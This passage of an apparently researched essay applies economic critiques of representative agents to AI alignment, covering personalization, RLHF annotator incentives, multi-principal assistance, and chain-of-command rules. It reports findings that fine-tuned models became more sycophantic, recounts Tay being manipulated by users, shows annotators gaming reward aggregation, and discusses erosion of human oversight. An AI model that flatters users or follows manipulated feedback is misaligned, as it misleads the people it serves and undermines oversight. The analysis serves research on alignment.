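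Personalization is also hard to evaluate. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that general reward models often failed to identify the response that suited a particular user, and that larger models were not reliably better. In one family, a 7-billion-parameter model was correct 66% to 75% of the time across three subject areas, while a 20-billion-parameter model was correct 63% to 67%. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.3 between reward models' scores and people's ratings of personalized responses. Trained annotators agreed only moderately, so the best judge may be the user who receives the response.

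Developers often use language models to simulate users, which can be misleading. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real ones, but identified a person's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Real participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. This is a reason to give experiments with simulated personas less weight than those with human ratings.

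A model that learns what a person likes may also learn to tell them what they want to hear. In *PRISM-X*, fine-tuning raised sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) by half a point on a ten-point scale, according to an AI grader. People gave higher ratings to more sycophantic models even after the researchers accounted for length and other traits. Users and models also tended to make each other more sycophantic from one message to the next.

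This figure combines the pooled and personalized models, so it does not show that personalization made the problem worse. Pooling does not prevent flattery if most people reward it. Halpern and colleagues favour a small set of reward functions partly because fully individual ones could create echo chambers. Kirk and colleagues argue that high ratings after a short conversation do not establish that a model serves people well over months or years, and this applies to every method that learns from such ratings.

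## Coordination failures that a model with one decision-maker cannot show

Pooled training harms some groups because people want different things. But people who want the same thing can also end up with an outcome none of them likes, because each controls only their own decisions. For this reason, Kirman thought representative-agent models were particularly ill-suited to studying unemployment.

### An economy without trade

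In the simplest one-household economy, the household owns the only firm, works for it and consumes everything the firm makes. The household has nobody to sell to or bargain with, and its plans cannot conflict with anyone else's. Kirman adds that such a world would have no meaningful stock market, and that the idea of one person knowing more than another would make little sense.

Unemployment is hard to describe in a model with one household. In Hartley's example, the household's hours can fall only if it starts to value leisure more. In more elaborate versions, hours can also fall because the household puts off work until pay is better or misreads prices. In a real recession, a worker may want a job at the going wage from a firm that would hire them if it expected more customers. Those customers may be other unemployed workers, who would spend more if they had jobs. Each party's decision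 is reasonable given what the others are doing, and a model with one decision-maker cannot represent that dependence.

Kirman also cites a group of "no trade" theorems. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves one for an economy with many traders. Suppose that these traders dislike risk and have already made every exchange that seemed worthwhile to both sides. Each then learns something in private. If one of them offers to sell shares, a buyer can infer that the seller has bad news about the shares. Each side knows that the other would agree only if it expected to gain, and there are no mutual gains left, so they never trade. The theorem supports Kirman only indirectly, because it shows that adding people to a model does not produce trade unless they also have a remaining reason to trade.

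His other point about trade is more damaging to the single-household model. The model's defenders assume that people looking for profitable deals bring the economy back to equilibrium. For that to happen, these people must differ from those who miss such deals, at least in what they know, and a model with one person leaves out that difference.

### Diamond's search economy

In 1982 Peter Diamond described an economy that can get stuck because trading partners are hard to find. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) gives a simplified version in which people cannot consume what they make and have to swap it for someone else's product.

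Suppose a product is worth 10 to the person who consumes it and costs 2 to make. Everyone in a large population decides whether to make one, and then meets one other person at random. If both have a product, they swap. Otherwise, any product they have spoils. The table shows what one person can expect.

| What everyone else does | Payoff from producing | Payoff from not producing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone produces | 8 | 0 |
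| Nobody produces | −2 | 0 |

Each person does best by producing if everyone else produces, and by doing nothing if nobody else does. Both outcomes are equilibria, because nobody gains by changing only their own decision. The outcome where nobody produces is a coordination failure, because everyone would prefer that all produce, but a person who starts producing alone loses 2.

Producing is worthwhile only if more than 20% of other people produce. If the share is slightly above 20%, others have a reason to start, and production spreads. If it is slightly below, producers stop, and production collapses.

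In Cooper and John's version, production costs vary, and each person chooses the highest cost they will accept. If a product is worth U and everyone else accepts costs up to e, one person's best limit is U·G(e), where G(e) is the share of costs below e and therefore the chance of meeting someone with a product. If U is 10 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, this equals e, so each person does best by using the same limit as everyone else. If everyone's limit is 5, people use half their opportunities to produce and gain 1.25 on average, whereas if it is 10, they use all of them and gain 5. If costs instead cluster around a middle value, there are three equilibria, including one where nobody produces and one where everybody does.

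People deciding whether to look for a trading partner ignore how their decision affects everyone else who is looking. The Nobel Prize (2010) committee's background paper calls this a search externality and explains that it gave governments a reason to manage total demand to steer the economy towards its best equilibrium.

### Identical people without a single decision-maker

Cooper and John noticed that several theories of unemployment had the same structure. Let V(eᵢ, e) be a person's payoff from activity eᵢ, such as effort or output, when everyone else's activity is e. There are positive spillovers if more activity by others makes the person better off, and strategic complementarity if it also makes the person want to do more. Let ρ be how much people increase their own activity when everyone else's rises by 1.

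Cooper and John prove that an economy of this kind can have several equilibria only if ρ is at least 1 somewhere. If spillovers are positive throughout, everyone is better off in equilibria with more activity, because a person gains when others become more active, even without changing anything, and may gain more by responding.

When ρ is between 0 and 1, the economy has one equilibrium, but individuals respond to a shock by more than they would if nobody else responded. In one of Cooper and John's examples, two sectors each spend half their income on the other's product. Each sector produces 20 units if outsiders buy 10 from it and 22 if they buy 11, because extra income in one sector raises demand in the other.

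The difference from a representative agent can be stated exactly. A person who cannot control the others increases eᵢ until a little more would bring no further gain, which means

∂V/∂eᵢ = 0.

A single decision-maker chooses everyone's activity at once and also counts the spillovers, which means

∂V/∂eᵢ + ∂V/∂e = 0.

Cooper and John define the second solution, the cooperative outcome, as the one that maximizes the welfare of a representative agent. In the table above, a single decision-maker would have everyone produce. An economist using a one-household model would predict full production and could not explain an economy in which production had stopped.

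All the people in that example have the same tastes, costs and opportunities, so the average of their preferences is also each person's own preference. The mistake is therefore assuming one decision-maker, not failing to meet Gorman's condition or the other requirements for aggregation. A better method of averaging preferences would not correct it, because a planner could know exactly what everyone wants and still not know which of the two outcomes they will reach. The multiple equilibria in the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem have a different source, which is the way demand adds up as prices change.

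Foley's *Social Interaction Models and Keynes' Macroeconomics* shows the same result for people with identical utility functions who respond to one another's actions, and applies it to labour markets, total demand and asset prices. Even a model with millions of different households will miss failures of demand if it assumes that everyone can sell as much as they like at the going price, because, as Cooper and John point out, such failures cannot occur in that economy.

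Kirman also objected to models of identical players. Economists using them often study one player's choice and assume that the rest do the same, which he thought replaced one kind of representative agent with another. He wanted models of people with conflicting interests who deal with each other directly. His objection is fair for models meant to describe real economies, but identical players are useful here because they let us study coordination separately from disagreement.

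Economists still use coordination failures to explain recessions. In *Coordinating business cycles*, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2025) developed a quantitative model in which each firm's sales depend on other firms' production, so firms want to expand when others do. This complementarity can trap an economy in a recession only if firms respond at least one for one to changes in each other's production, which economists have to establish separately for each case.

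### Principals who gain by misreporting

A developer who trains one AI model for many people gives them a single decision-maker, which could in principle direct everybody to the better outcome. But the people remain separate, and each may try to influence what the model learns.

In the standard assistance game, a robot acts for one person whose preferences it does not know and has to learn from that person's behaviour. Both want the person to do well, so the person has every reason to teach the robot accurately. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the theory to several people. The robot tries to maximize the sum of their payoffs, while each person wants to maximize their own.

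Suppose that Ann wants a shared office at 18 degrees and Ben wants it at 22. Each sets the temperature for a day while a robot watches, and from then on the robot uses the average. If both are honest, it chooses 20. But if Ben sets 26 on his day, the average is 22, exactly what he wants. In general, the best demonstration for one of N people is

N × (own ideal) − (sum of the others' demonstrations).

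Ann can reply by setting a lower temperature, which gives Ben a reason to go higher. If the thermostat runs from 10 to 30, they end up at those two extremes and the robot chooses 20, as it would have if they had been honest, but they have also had two miserable days. Both would gain by returning to honesty together, but neither would gain by doing so alone, as long as the demonstration days matter much less to them than the final setting.

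Fickinger and colleagues tested a similar method in a simulated grid of 30 squares, where two people each demonstrated a route and a robot fitted one reward function to both. The second person did best by being honest when the two valued some of the same features, but did better with a misleading route when the first valued only a feature that the second did not care about. In a follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Critch and colleagues proved that a computer can quickly work out the best misleading demonstration, so the difficulty of the calculation does not protect against such demonstrations.

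The follow-up cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real case. Tay learned from Twitter conversations in 2016, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it many extreme messages. Tay was not designed to balance its users' preferences, so the case mainly shows that some people will work to steer a system that learns from them.

RLHF is open to the same tactics. In the example with five annotators, two rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst and three rank them C, A, B. If all five report honestly, A wins with a Borda score of 0.7. But if the three pretend to rank A last, its score drops to 0.4 and their favourite, C, wins with 0.6. The other two can then pretend to rank B first, so that B wins with 0.7. All five annotators prefer A to B, so everyone is worse off than if they had all been honest.

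Allan Gibbard proved that if people may have any preferences, a rule under which nobody ever gains by misreporting them must let one person decide, limit the choice to two outcomes, or choose at random between rules of these kinds.

Fickinger and colleagues try to discourage lying by having people live with the direct results of their demonstrations. Ben would be less keen to set the temperature to 26 degrees if he had to work in that heat for a month. They prove that honesty is always the best strategy if people care enough about those results.

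Even a moderate loss from lying can make honesty the better choice. Suppose a voter values three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and one of the other two voters chooses the second option while the other chooses the third. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, settled by a random draw worth 0.33 on average. Voting for the second option is worth 0.4, so the voter does better by lying. Now suppose each voter also receives the option they vote for, once, before the group decision. Honesty is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. In elections with three voters and three options, a third of possible preferences could make a voter gain by lying, and this change cuts that share to a ninth.

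Annotators who compare two responses usually lose nothing by misreporting which one they prefer, because they do not have to use the response they mark as better. Users who rely on the response they pick end up with a worse one if they choose against their preference. By this argument, choices people make in their own work should be harder to manipulate than judgments developers collect from annotators.

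### What honesty costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that fit a separate reward function to each annotator and then combine them. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting.

In one example, two responses are scored on two features, which we can think of as detail and politeness. Response A scores 0.5 on both. Response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on politeness. One annotator cares only about detail and the other only about politeness, so A is worth 1 in total and B 0.75. If both are honest, a method that maximizes the total chooses A. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like detail, A appears to be worth 0 to them, and its total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75. The method then chooses B, which raises the first annotator's satisfaction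 from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other's from 0.5 to 0. A similar lie works against *MaxMin-RLHF*, which is designed to help whoever is worst off.

The harm can be much greater. Suppose one response is nearly worthless to everybody but scores very high on a feature nobody cares about, such as the number of headings. If one annotator benefits slightly from this response and claims to care intensely about headings, the method may choose it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single annotator can destroy almost all the value of the trained model in this way, however many others are honest.

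Ruling out such lies completely can also leave annotators much less satisfied with the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, a strategyproof method can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. For example, suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite response, which is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all ten value a compromise at 0.99. Letting a randomly chosen annotator decide gives nobody a reason to lie, but the compromise never wins, and average satisfaction is 0.1 instead of 0.99. This is the worst case, and if the annotators agreed, letting one of them decide would not lower average satisfaction.

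Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that avoids this loss but leaves annotators a small incentive to misreport. It estimates how much weight each annotator puts on each feature and uses the median weight, with an allowance for uncertainty. If three people want a room at 18, 20 and 22 degrees, the third can raise the average to 22 by claiming to want 28, but the median stays at 20. They prove that an annotator's possible gain from misreporting shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons each annotator makes.

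The proof assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently, but in practice a more detailed answer is usually longer. The method's guarantee about average satisfaction also depends on the median weight being close to the average weight, which fails if opinions are lopsided. If 70% of annotators give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 30% give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.23 and the median is −0.1, no matter how many annotators there are. The method would then avoid a feature that is good for people on average.

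Another approach is to break the problem into choices between two options, where a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use each person's reported preferences only to determine how they would vote on each choice the model will face, so someone who exaggerates still has one vote. They prove that this method is strategyproof, and that if everyone has the same preferences it does what they all want. Gibbard's theorem does not apply because they restrict preferences to those in which a person's total satisfaction is the sum of their satisfaction with each choice. Like any majority vote, the method ignores how strongly people feel.

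Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF can, only in a limiting case, produce the same results on average as letting a randomly chosen person decide, which is strategyproof, meaning that no one gains by lying about their preferences. Whether RLHF rewards lying therefore depends partly on the options the model chooses between and how annotators choose.

These results concern what annotators could gain by lying, not how often they lie. A paid annotator who contributes a few comparisons out of thousands and may never use the model has little to gain. The incentive is stronger when annotators represent the public on a disputed subject or when an organized group can contribute many comparisons.

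### Principals with different beliefs

The people an AI system serves can also disagree about facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks how two such parties, for example two countries or a couple who share a household robot, should combine their interests. He shows that the obvious approach, having the machine maximize a sum of their utilities with fixed weights, can be worse for both of them.

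In his example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could agree to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each would then expect a utility of

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27,

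whereas half a cake would give each of them 20.

A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this agreement. The colour does not change how much anyone enjoys cake, so seeing it does not change the weighted sum for any division of the cake. If Alice's weight is below a third, Bob always gets the whole cake, and if it is above two thirds, Alice does. Between those weights, they always split it. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these options tie, but no way of breaking the tie gives both people 27.

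The robot has to change the weights after it sees the colour. Critch proves that an efficient policy multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the robot observed. If Alice and Bob start with 0.5 each and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake is worth 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it is worth (0.45 + 0.05) × 20 = 10.

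Critch also proves that every efficient policy maximizes some fixed weighted sum of the utilities the parties expect before the machine observes anything. The error is to apply the same weights again after the observation. If both parties have the same beliefs, the weights never need to change, and one combined utility function is enough. In Diamond's economy, by contrast, even identical people could fail to coordinate.

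The rule could have harsh results. If Alice correctly predicts three such observations in a row and Bob gets them wrong, her weight becomes 729 times his. Bob would have accepted this beforehand because he expected to win, but few people would want to lose influence over a shared system for making bad forecasts.

Critch assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thought that Bob had seen evidence she had not, she would have reason to revise her own view and might no longer want the bet. Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem rests on similar reasoning. It does not conflict with Critch's result, because its traders have already made every bet that their earlier beliefs justified, and Alice and Bob have not.

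Critch also notes that a policy serving only Alice is efficient, so efficiency does not settle how much weight each party should start with. Critch adds that, in bargaining over the weights, each side could exaggerate how well it would do without an agreement, and that people might misstate their beliefs.

### Separate systems for separate people

If two parties cannot agree on how to share a system, Critch expects each to get its own, which could mean household robots with conflicting orders or an arms race between countries. Each system would then have a single principal and would not have to combine different parties' preferences, but the parties would still have a coordination problem with each other.

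Suppose everyone in the table above has an AI agent that knows their preferences perfectly and advises them on whether to produce. If nobody else is producing, the agent should advise its user not to produce, because the user would lose 2 by producing. Every agent gives its user the best possible advice, but everyone gets 0 instead of 8. A test that examined one agent at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

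Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient" to keep people in control of society. In their view, economies serve human needs fairly well partly because those economies depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI replaces most workers, people could lose both their wages and their influence as consumers.

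Competition makes this hard to stop. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI systems decide faster, so each company has a reason to reduce oversight even if all of them dislike the result. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to coordinate a response.

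This trap needs a different remedy from Diamond's. In the production example, people only need confidence that others will produce, and once everyone is producing, nobody wants to stop. Now suppose that a company gains 2 by dropping oversight and its rival loses 3. If both drop it, each is worse off by 1. A promise to keep oversight would not be enough, because each could still gain 2 by breaking the promise, so they would need an enforceable rule.

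Kulveit and colleagues base their case on economic reasoning and history, not on experiments with AI agents. Their case depends on the assumptions that AI systems can replace people in most kinds of work and that governments fail to redistribute income or regulate effectively. AI agents might make some coordination easier, since they could exchange conditional offers quickly. In Diamond's economy, agents would escape the bad equilibrium if they could all commit to producing on the condition that more than 20% of the others did.

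To find out whether well-aligned agents produce poor joint outcomes in practice, researchers would have to study agents that serve different users. They would need to measure how well each agent served its own user, given what the other agents did, and separately whether a different combination of choices would have left every user better off. Averaging users' ratings would not be enough, because users may be satisfied with their agents' advice without knowing that a better joint outcome was possible.

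## Whether a lesson about economic models applies to alignment targets

Kirman criticized the representative agent as a description of the economy. An economist who models one household claims that it behaves like millions of real households, and data can show that the claim is false. A developer who trains an AI system to serve one set of preferences may instead be choosing a goal, which can match nobody's own preferences without being false.

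In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for such a goal. He concluded that anyone who chooses consistently for a group and respects its unanimous preferences must act as if maximizing a single utility function.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the theorem's three assumptions. They concern lotteries, which are options with uncertain results:

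- Each person's ranking follows expected utility theory. Every outcome has a utility, and the value of a lottery is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The group's ranking also follows expected utility theory.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, the group ranks it at least as high. If it is also better for someone, the group ranks it higher.

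The group's utility must then have the form

U(x) = w₁·U₁(x) + w₂·U₂(x) + … + wₙ·Uₙ(x),

where Uᵢ is person i's utility and the weights w are positive numbers that stay the same whatever the outcome x.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why by dividing fruit between two people. Suppose that Ann would like an apple, Ben would like a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. Let V be the group's utility, with V = 0 if both get coconuts. Now compare two coin flips. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Ben a strawberry. Each person has a 50% chance of getting the fruit they want either way, so neither cares which coin flip the group uses. The group must therefore be indifferent too, which means

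½·V(apple, strawberry) + ½·0 = ½·V(apple, coconut) + ½·V(coconut, strawberry).

Doubling both sides shows that the value of pleasing both people equals the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Ben alone. When only Ann's fruit varies, the group's ranking has to follow hers, so the value of pleasing Ann alone is her utility multiplied by a fixed weight. The same is true of Ben.

A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies this to AI. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI system should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. The post warns that any alternative to adding up utilities can lead the system to a choice that is bad for everyone. For example, suppose a system maximizes the utility of whoever ends up worst off. It can give Ann and Ben 0.4 each, or flip a coin and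 give one of them 1 and the other 0. Both would prefer the coin flip, which is worth 0.5 to each on average, but the system gives them 0.4 each.

Kirman's third objection does not apply to Harsanyi's function either, because a sum with positive weights cannot rank A above B if everyone prefers B. But standard RLHF does not produce this function, since its reward model can fail to give the highest score to the response with the highest average utility and can reverse a unanimous preference. A developer who cites Harsanyi to justify a single target still has to show that the reward model approximates Harsanyi's function.

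### Objections to the theorem

The theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten leaves her preferences unchanged but makes her count ten times as much in a simple sum. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in the group. His argument still requires a common scale for different people's utilities, which their choices alone do not provide.

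The objection that philosophers discuss most comes from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, who argued that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between lotteries and may not measure how well off people are. Suppose welfare has its own scale, and Ann and Ben dislike risk so much that each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. One policy gives them welfare of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. The first has more total welfare (100 against 72), but the second has more total utility (12 against 10). If the weights are equal, the second policy ranks higher under Harsanyi's theorem, so the theorem does not support maximizing total welfare.

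Greaves replies that "welfare" had no precise scale before decision theory provided one. Harsanyi chose a reasonable scale and showed what followed, and in her view the remaining dispute is about what "welfare" means. An AI developer who accepts the three assumptions can largely ignore this dispute, because the system should maximize the weighted sum whatever we call it. The choice of weights affects the system's behavior far more.

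The assumptions are also open to doubt. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying expected utility theory to a group. If giving the last dose of a medicine to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben, the theory implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann. Many people would think the coin toss fairer. Someone who values equality could also reject the step in the fruit example, because one coin flip always treats Ann and Ben alike while the other always disappoints exactly one of them.

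Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that the argument works for risk, where everybody accepts the same probabilities, but not for uncertainty, where people may have different beliefs. Critch's cake-dividing robot illustrates the problem, because fixed weights prevented it from carrying out a bet both its principals wanted.

### When an institution has settled the conflict

One agent can accurately represent people with different tastes if they have a way to settle their conflicts. Samuelson (1956) proved in *Social Indifference Curves* that a community does not in general have a single set of preferences over total quantities of goods, and used a family to explain an exception. Suppose family members agree on how much each person's needs count, and whenever prices or earnings change, they move money among themselves to do as well as possible by that standard. The family's total purchases then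 look like those of one consistent person.

Varian (1981), in *Social Indifference Curves and Aggregate Demand*, gives a short proof that the family's choices never contradict one another. If the family buys one total basket when it could have afforded another, the basket it buys must rank at least as high by the family's standard. With enough data, an economist could recover that standard from the purchases, so the representative's preferences would be a guide to the family's welfare as well as its spending.

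Varian extends the result to governments, which may redistribute through taxes or rationing instead of direct payments. This mainly requires that the highest welfare they can achieve has diminishing returns to the total amount of goods. To judge a new policy this way, an economist must also assume that the government still accepts its old standard and will make the transfers. Varian calls these assumptions "somewhat heroic". If a policy gives Ann 30 and takes 20 from Ben, the representative gains 10, but Ben loses unless Ann compensates him.

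A family may also act like one person because one member controls the money. *Samuelson's Dr. Jekyll and Mrs. Jekyll Problem* (2009) discusses this possibility in connection with Gary Becker's "rotten kid" model. Suppose a selfish son could gain 10 by doing something that costs his parent 30, and the parent always divides the family's income equally. The family would have 20 less in total and the son would end up with 10 less, so he is better off not doing it.

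Markets can settle conflicts without a shared standard. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. For any set of weights, he found the division of goods that maximizes the sum, and the matching prices. His rule then lowers a person's weight if their goods cost more than they can afford and raises it if they have money left over. Some set of weights needs no adjustment, and its division of goods and prices form a competitive equilibrium.

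Each person's weight in this equilibrium is inversely proportional to the value they get from an extra unit of income. Suppose utility is the logarithm of consumption, and Ann consumes 90 and Ben 10. An extra unit is worth nine times as much to Ben, so Ann's weight is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.1. As Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out, the people with the least need get the greatest weight. The market maximizes a single function, but maximizing it reproduces the existing distribution of wealth and is no evidence that the distribution is fair.

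These weights can stay fixed over time if markets are complete, meaning that people can insure against every event that affects them. If Ann earns 100 in wet years and nothing in dry ones, and Ben the reverse, they can sign a contract that gives each 50 every year. George Constantinides showed in 1982 that a representative agent can then reproduce equilibrium prices. Leisen (2020) adds that this agent may need a different form for different lengths of time, and need not have the same kind of risk aversion as the people it represents.

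Real people cannot insure against every loss of income. Constantinides and Duffie (1996) showed in *Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers* that when people cannot insure against lasting shocks to their earnings, share prices depend on how unevenly consumption grows across people as well as on its average growth. Average consumption alone then cannot explain prices.

Ordinary RLHF has no counterpart to the family's transfers or the insurance contract. In the painkiller example, 30% of annotators prefer the answer with a warning, and they get nothing in return when the other answer wins. Some other institution would have to settle the conflict. A company has managers who can decide what it wants, so treating it as one operator may be reasonable for its internal work. A legislature could set priorities for an AI system that assesses benefit claims. If a developer trains a model to maximize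 revenue, the market determines how much weight each customer's preferences get, with the most going to those who would pay most.

### Whether a coherent group needs one utility function

Participants in alignment forums have also suggested that an advanced AI system might not need a utility function, if a market of sensible traders has none and yet nobody can exploit it. Some looked for support in economists' theorems on the non-existence of representative agents, but reported finding no result general enough.

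Jackson and Yariv's theorem does not settle whether the lesson applies to alignment targets, because it rules out only a representative with the same kind of utility function as the group's members. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem comes closer to settling this. When Ann and Ben bought more apples at a higher price, no utility function could explain their combined purchases. But nobody could exploit this apparent inconsistency, because Ann and Ben would each refuse any trade that made them worse off.

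Negishi's weights help explain when a market has a utility function. The weights change when wealth moves between traders, unless contracts fix everyone's share in advance. *Why Not Subagents?* similarly revises its argument because traders can gain by committing to future trades. The economic results therefore suggest that a group's coherence depends partly on which agreements its members can make and enforce. They do not show that every capable AI system must have a utility function, nor do they show whose preferences it should serve.

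### One operator as a first step

Some alignment researchers study a single operator without claiming that one person can represent humanity. In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano called an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. He deliberately kept this definition narrow and treated conflict between operators as a separate problem.

There is a strong case for starting with a single principal, because a system that deceives its only user will not become trustworthy when it has a million. LaCroix's account of misalignment supports this point, since problems can arise between one person and one system even when the system's objective is exactly right, if the person can't tell what the system is doing or verify its results.

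In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger distinguish cases by whether one or many people delegate to one or many AI systems, and argue that the case with many of both needs its own research. Methods that work for one person and one system may not work for many. Success with one operator could also lead to many such systems being used before anyone has worked out how they should interact.

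Some methods for aligning AI with one person also apply to groups. Better ways of learning one person's preferences would improve any method that fits a separate reward function to each annotator. Other methods assume the principal has no reason to mislead the system, which may be false once several people share it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that little is lost when people who disagree each have their own AI system, as long as each system hardly affects anyone but its user. But if a system can seriously harm others, disagreement about how it operates could lead to conflict or exploitation. Aligning a writing assistant with one person is therefore easier to defend than doing the same with a system that controls a shared water supply.

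Central banks mostly kept using models with a single household for twenty years after Krusell and Smith published a method for solving models with many different households. This is also a reason to watch how long a simplification adopted as a first step stays in use.

### Rules that rank several parties

AI companies now publish rules that name more than one party. The constitution that Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026 lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators who build products with Claude, and users. Claude is generally meant to trust them in that order, but operators may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec have a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules override instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those instructions override users' requests.

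Under these documents, a system can clearly have more than one principal. They specify whose instructions take priority when principals conflict, so they do not need to combine everyone's preferences into one score. This chain of command is closer to Becker's model of the family, where one member has the final say, than to Samuelson's, where the family settles conflicts by a shared standard.

A theorem by Kenneth Arrow helps explain the appeal of a strict chain of command. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies it to RLHF. Arrow proved that if a voting rule turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, respects unanimity, and ranks each pair of options without regard to the others, then one person must decide everything. Harsanyi's sum avoids this result by using the strength of people's preferences, which rankings leave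 out. A strict chain of command is consistent with the result because it puts one party in charge.

Developers who do combine rankings have to choose a voting rule, and the choice can determine the outcome. In an example based on Mishra's, 30% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 45% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. B wins if the rule counts only first places. But A wins a run-off between A and B by 55% to 45%, because C's supporters prefer A to B. Mishra therefore wants developers to disclose their voting rules, so that outsiders can compare models.

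Giving each user control over private matters can also conflict with unanimity, as Sen showed in a theorem that Mishra applies to AI. Suppose an assistant could tell crude jokes to Pat, to Lee or to neither. Pat would most like neither to hear the jokes, but would rather hear them than let Lee enjoy them. Lee would most like Pat to hear them, but would rather hear them than have neither do so. If each controls what the assistant tells them, only Lee hears the jokes, although both would prefer that only Pat did. Mishra concludes that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. This is too strong, because the conflict arises only for some combinations of preferences, such as when people care about each other's private choices.

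Publishing a ranking doesn't settle who should write it. The company decides which parties count, what each may control and which rules nobody can override. People affected by a system they never use have no place in the chain of command, although the company can write rules to protect them. LaCroix argues that whose interests count is a question of governance, and that affected communities need ways to contest the answer. In predictive policing, for example, the people most affected by a system often have the least power to correct it.

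The assumption of a single principal has therefore partly moved from the reward model to whoever writes the rules. This is still an improvement in one respect, because outsiders can read and criticize a written ranking more easily than the weights hidden in a reward model. Laws and public consultation could also limit the company's discretion, but the company still makes the final decision if it is free to ignore the consultation.

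### Standards tied to social roles

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes instead that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car would obey the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant would admit uncertainty about what its user wants, leave hard personal choices to the user, and refuse to help harm other people.

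On this view, people often misdescribe what RLHF already does. Developers usually ask annotators whether a response is helpful or harmless rather than what they personally want, so their answers are evidence about a standard. Adding up people's enjoyment could be a mistake even if everyone answered honestly. For example, even if most users would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, a fair standard might give copyright holders a veto.

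Under this proposal, a system has to learn only a limited set of rules instead of everyone's preferences about everything, and people can agree on a rule without agreeing on how to compare all possible outcomes. If actual negotiations fail, a developer might use the rules that people would have accepted in a fair negotiation. But someone then has to judge what those people would have accepted, and that judgment could again replace a divided public with an imagined agreement.

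A standard also does not remove disagreement about how to apply it. Annotators who agree that an assistant should be harmless may still disagree about which answers cause harm, and a developer who merges their judgments into one score faces the same problems as before. Annotators may agree more on a narrow question than on a broad one, but developers would have to measure this for each role.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that negotiators could endorse bad values if enough of them hold those values. Where bribery is normal, the parties might agree that an assistant should help arrange bribes. Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed minimum instead. Systems should try to solve users' problems competently, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. People's different values would guide choices only within those limits.

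This proposal is openly a choice of target and not a claim to represent everyone's preferences, so Kirman's objections to a representative have little force against it. It does need to justify who has the authority to set the minimum. Some of its limits are also less fixed than they first appear. For example, Kazeev and Phan would let an assistant write a persuasive sales pitch, provided it does not invent a testimonial, because users would abandon an assistant that refused such requests.

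### Training a system against its stand-in

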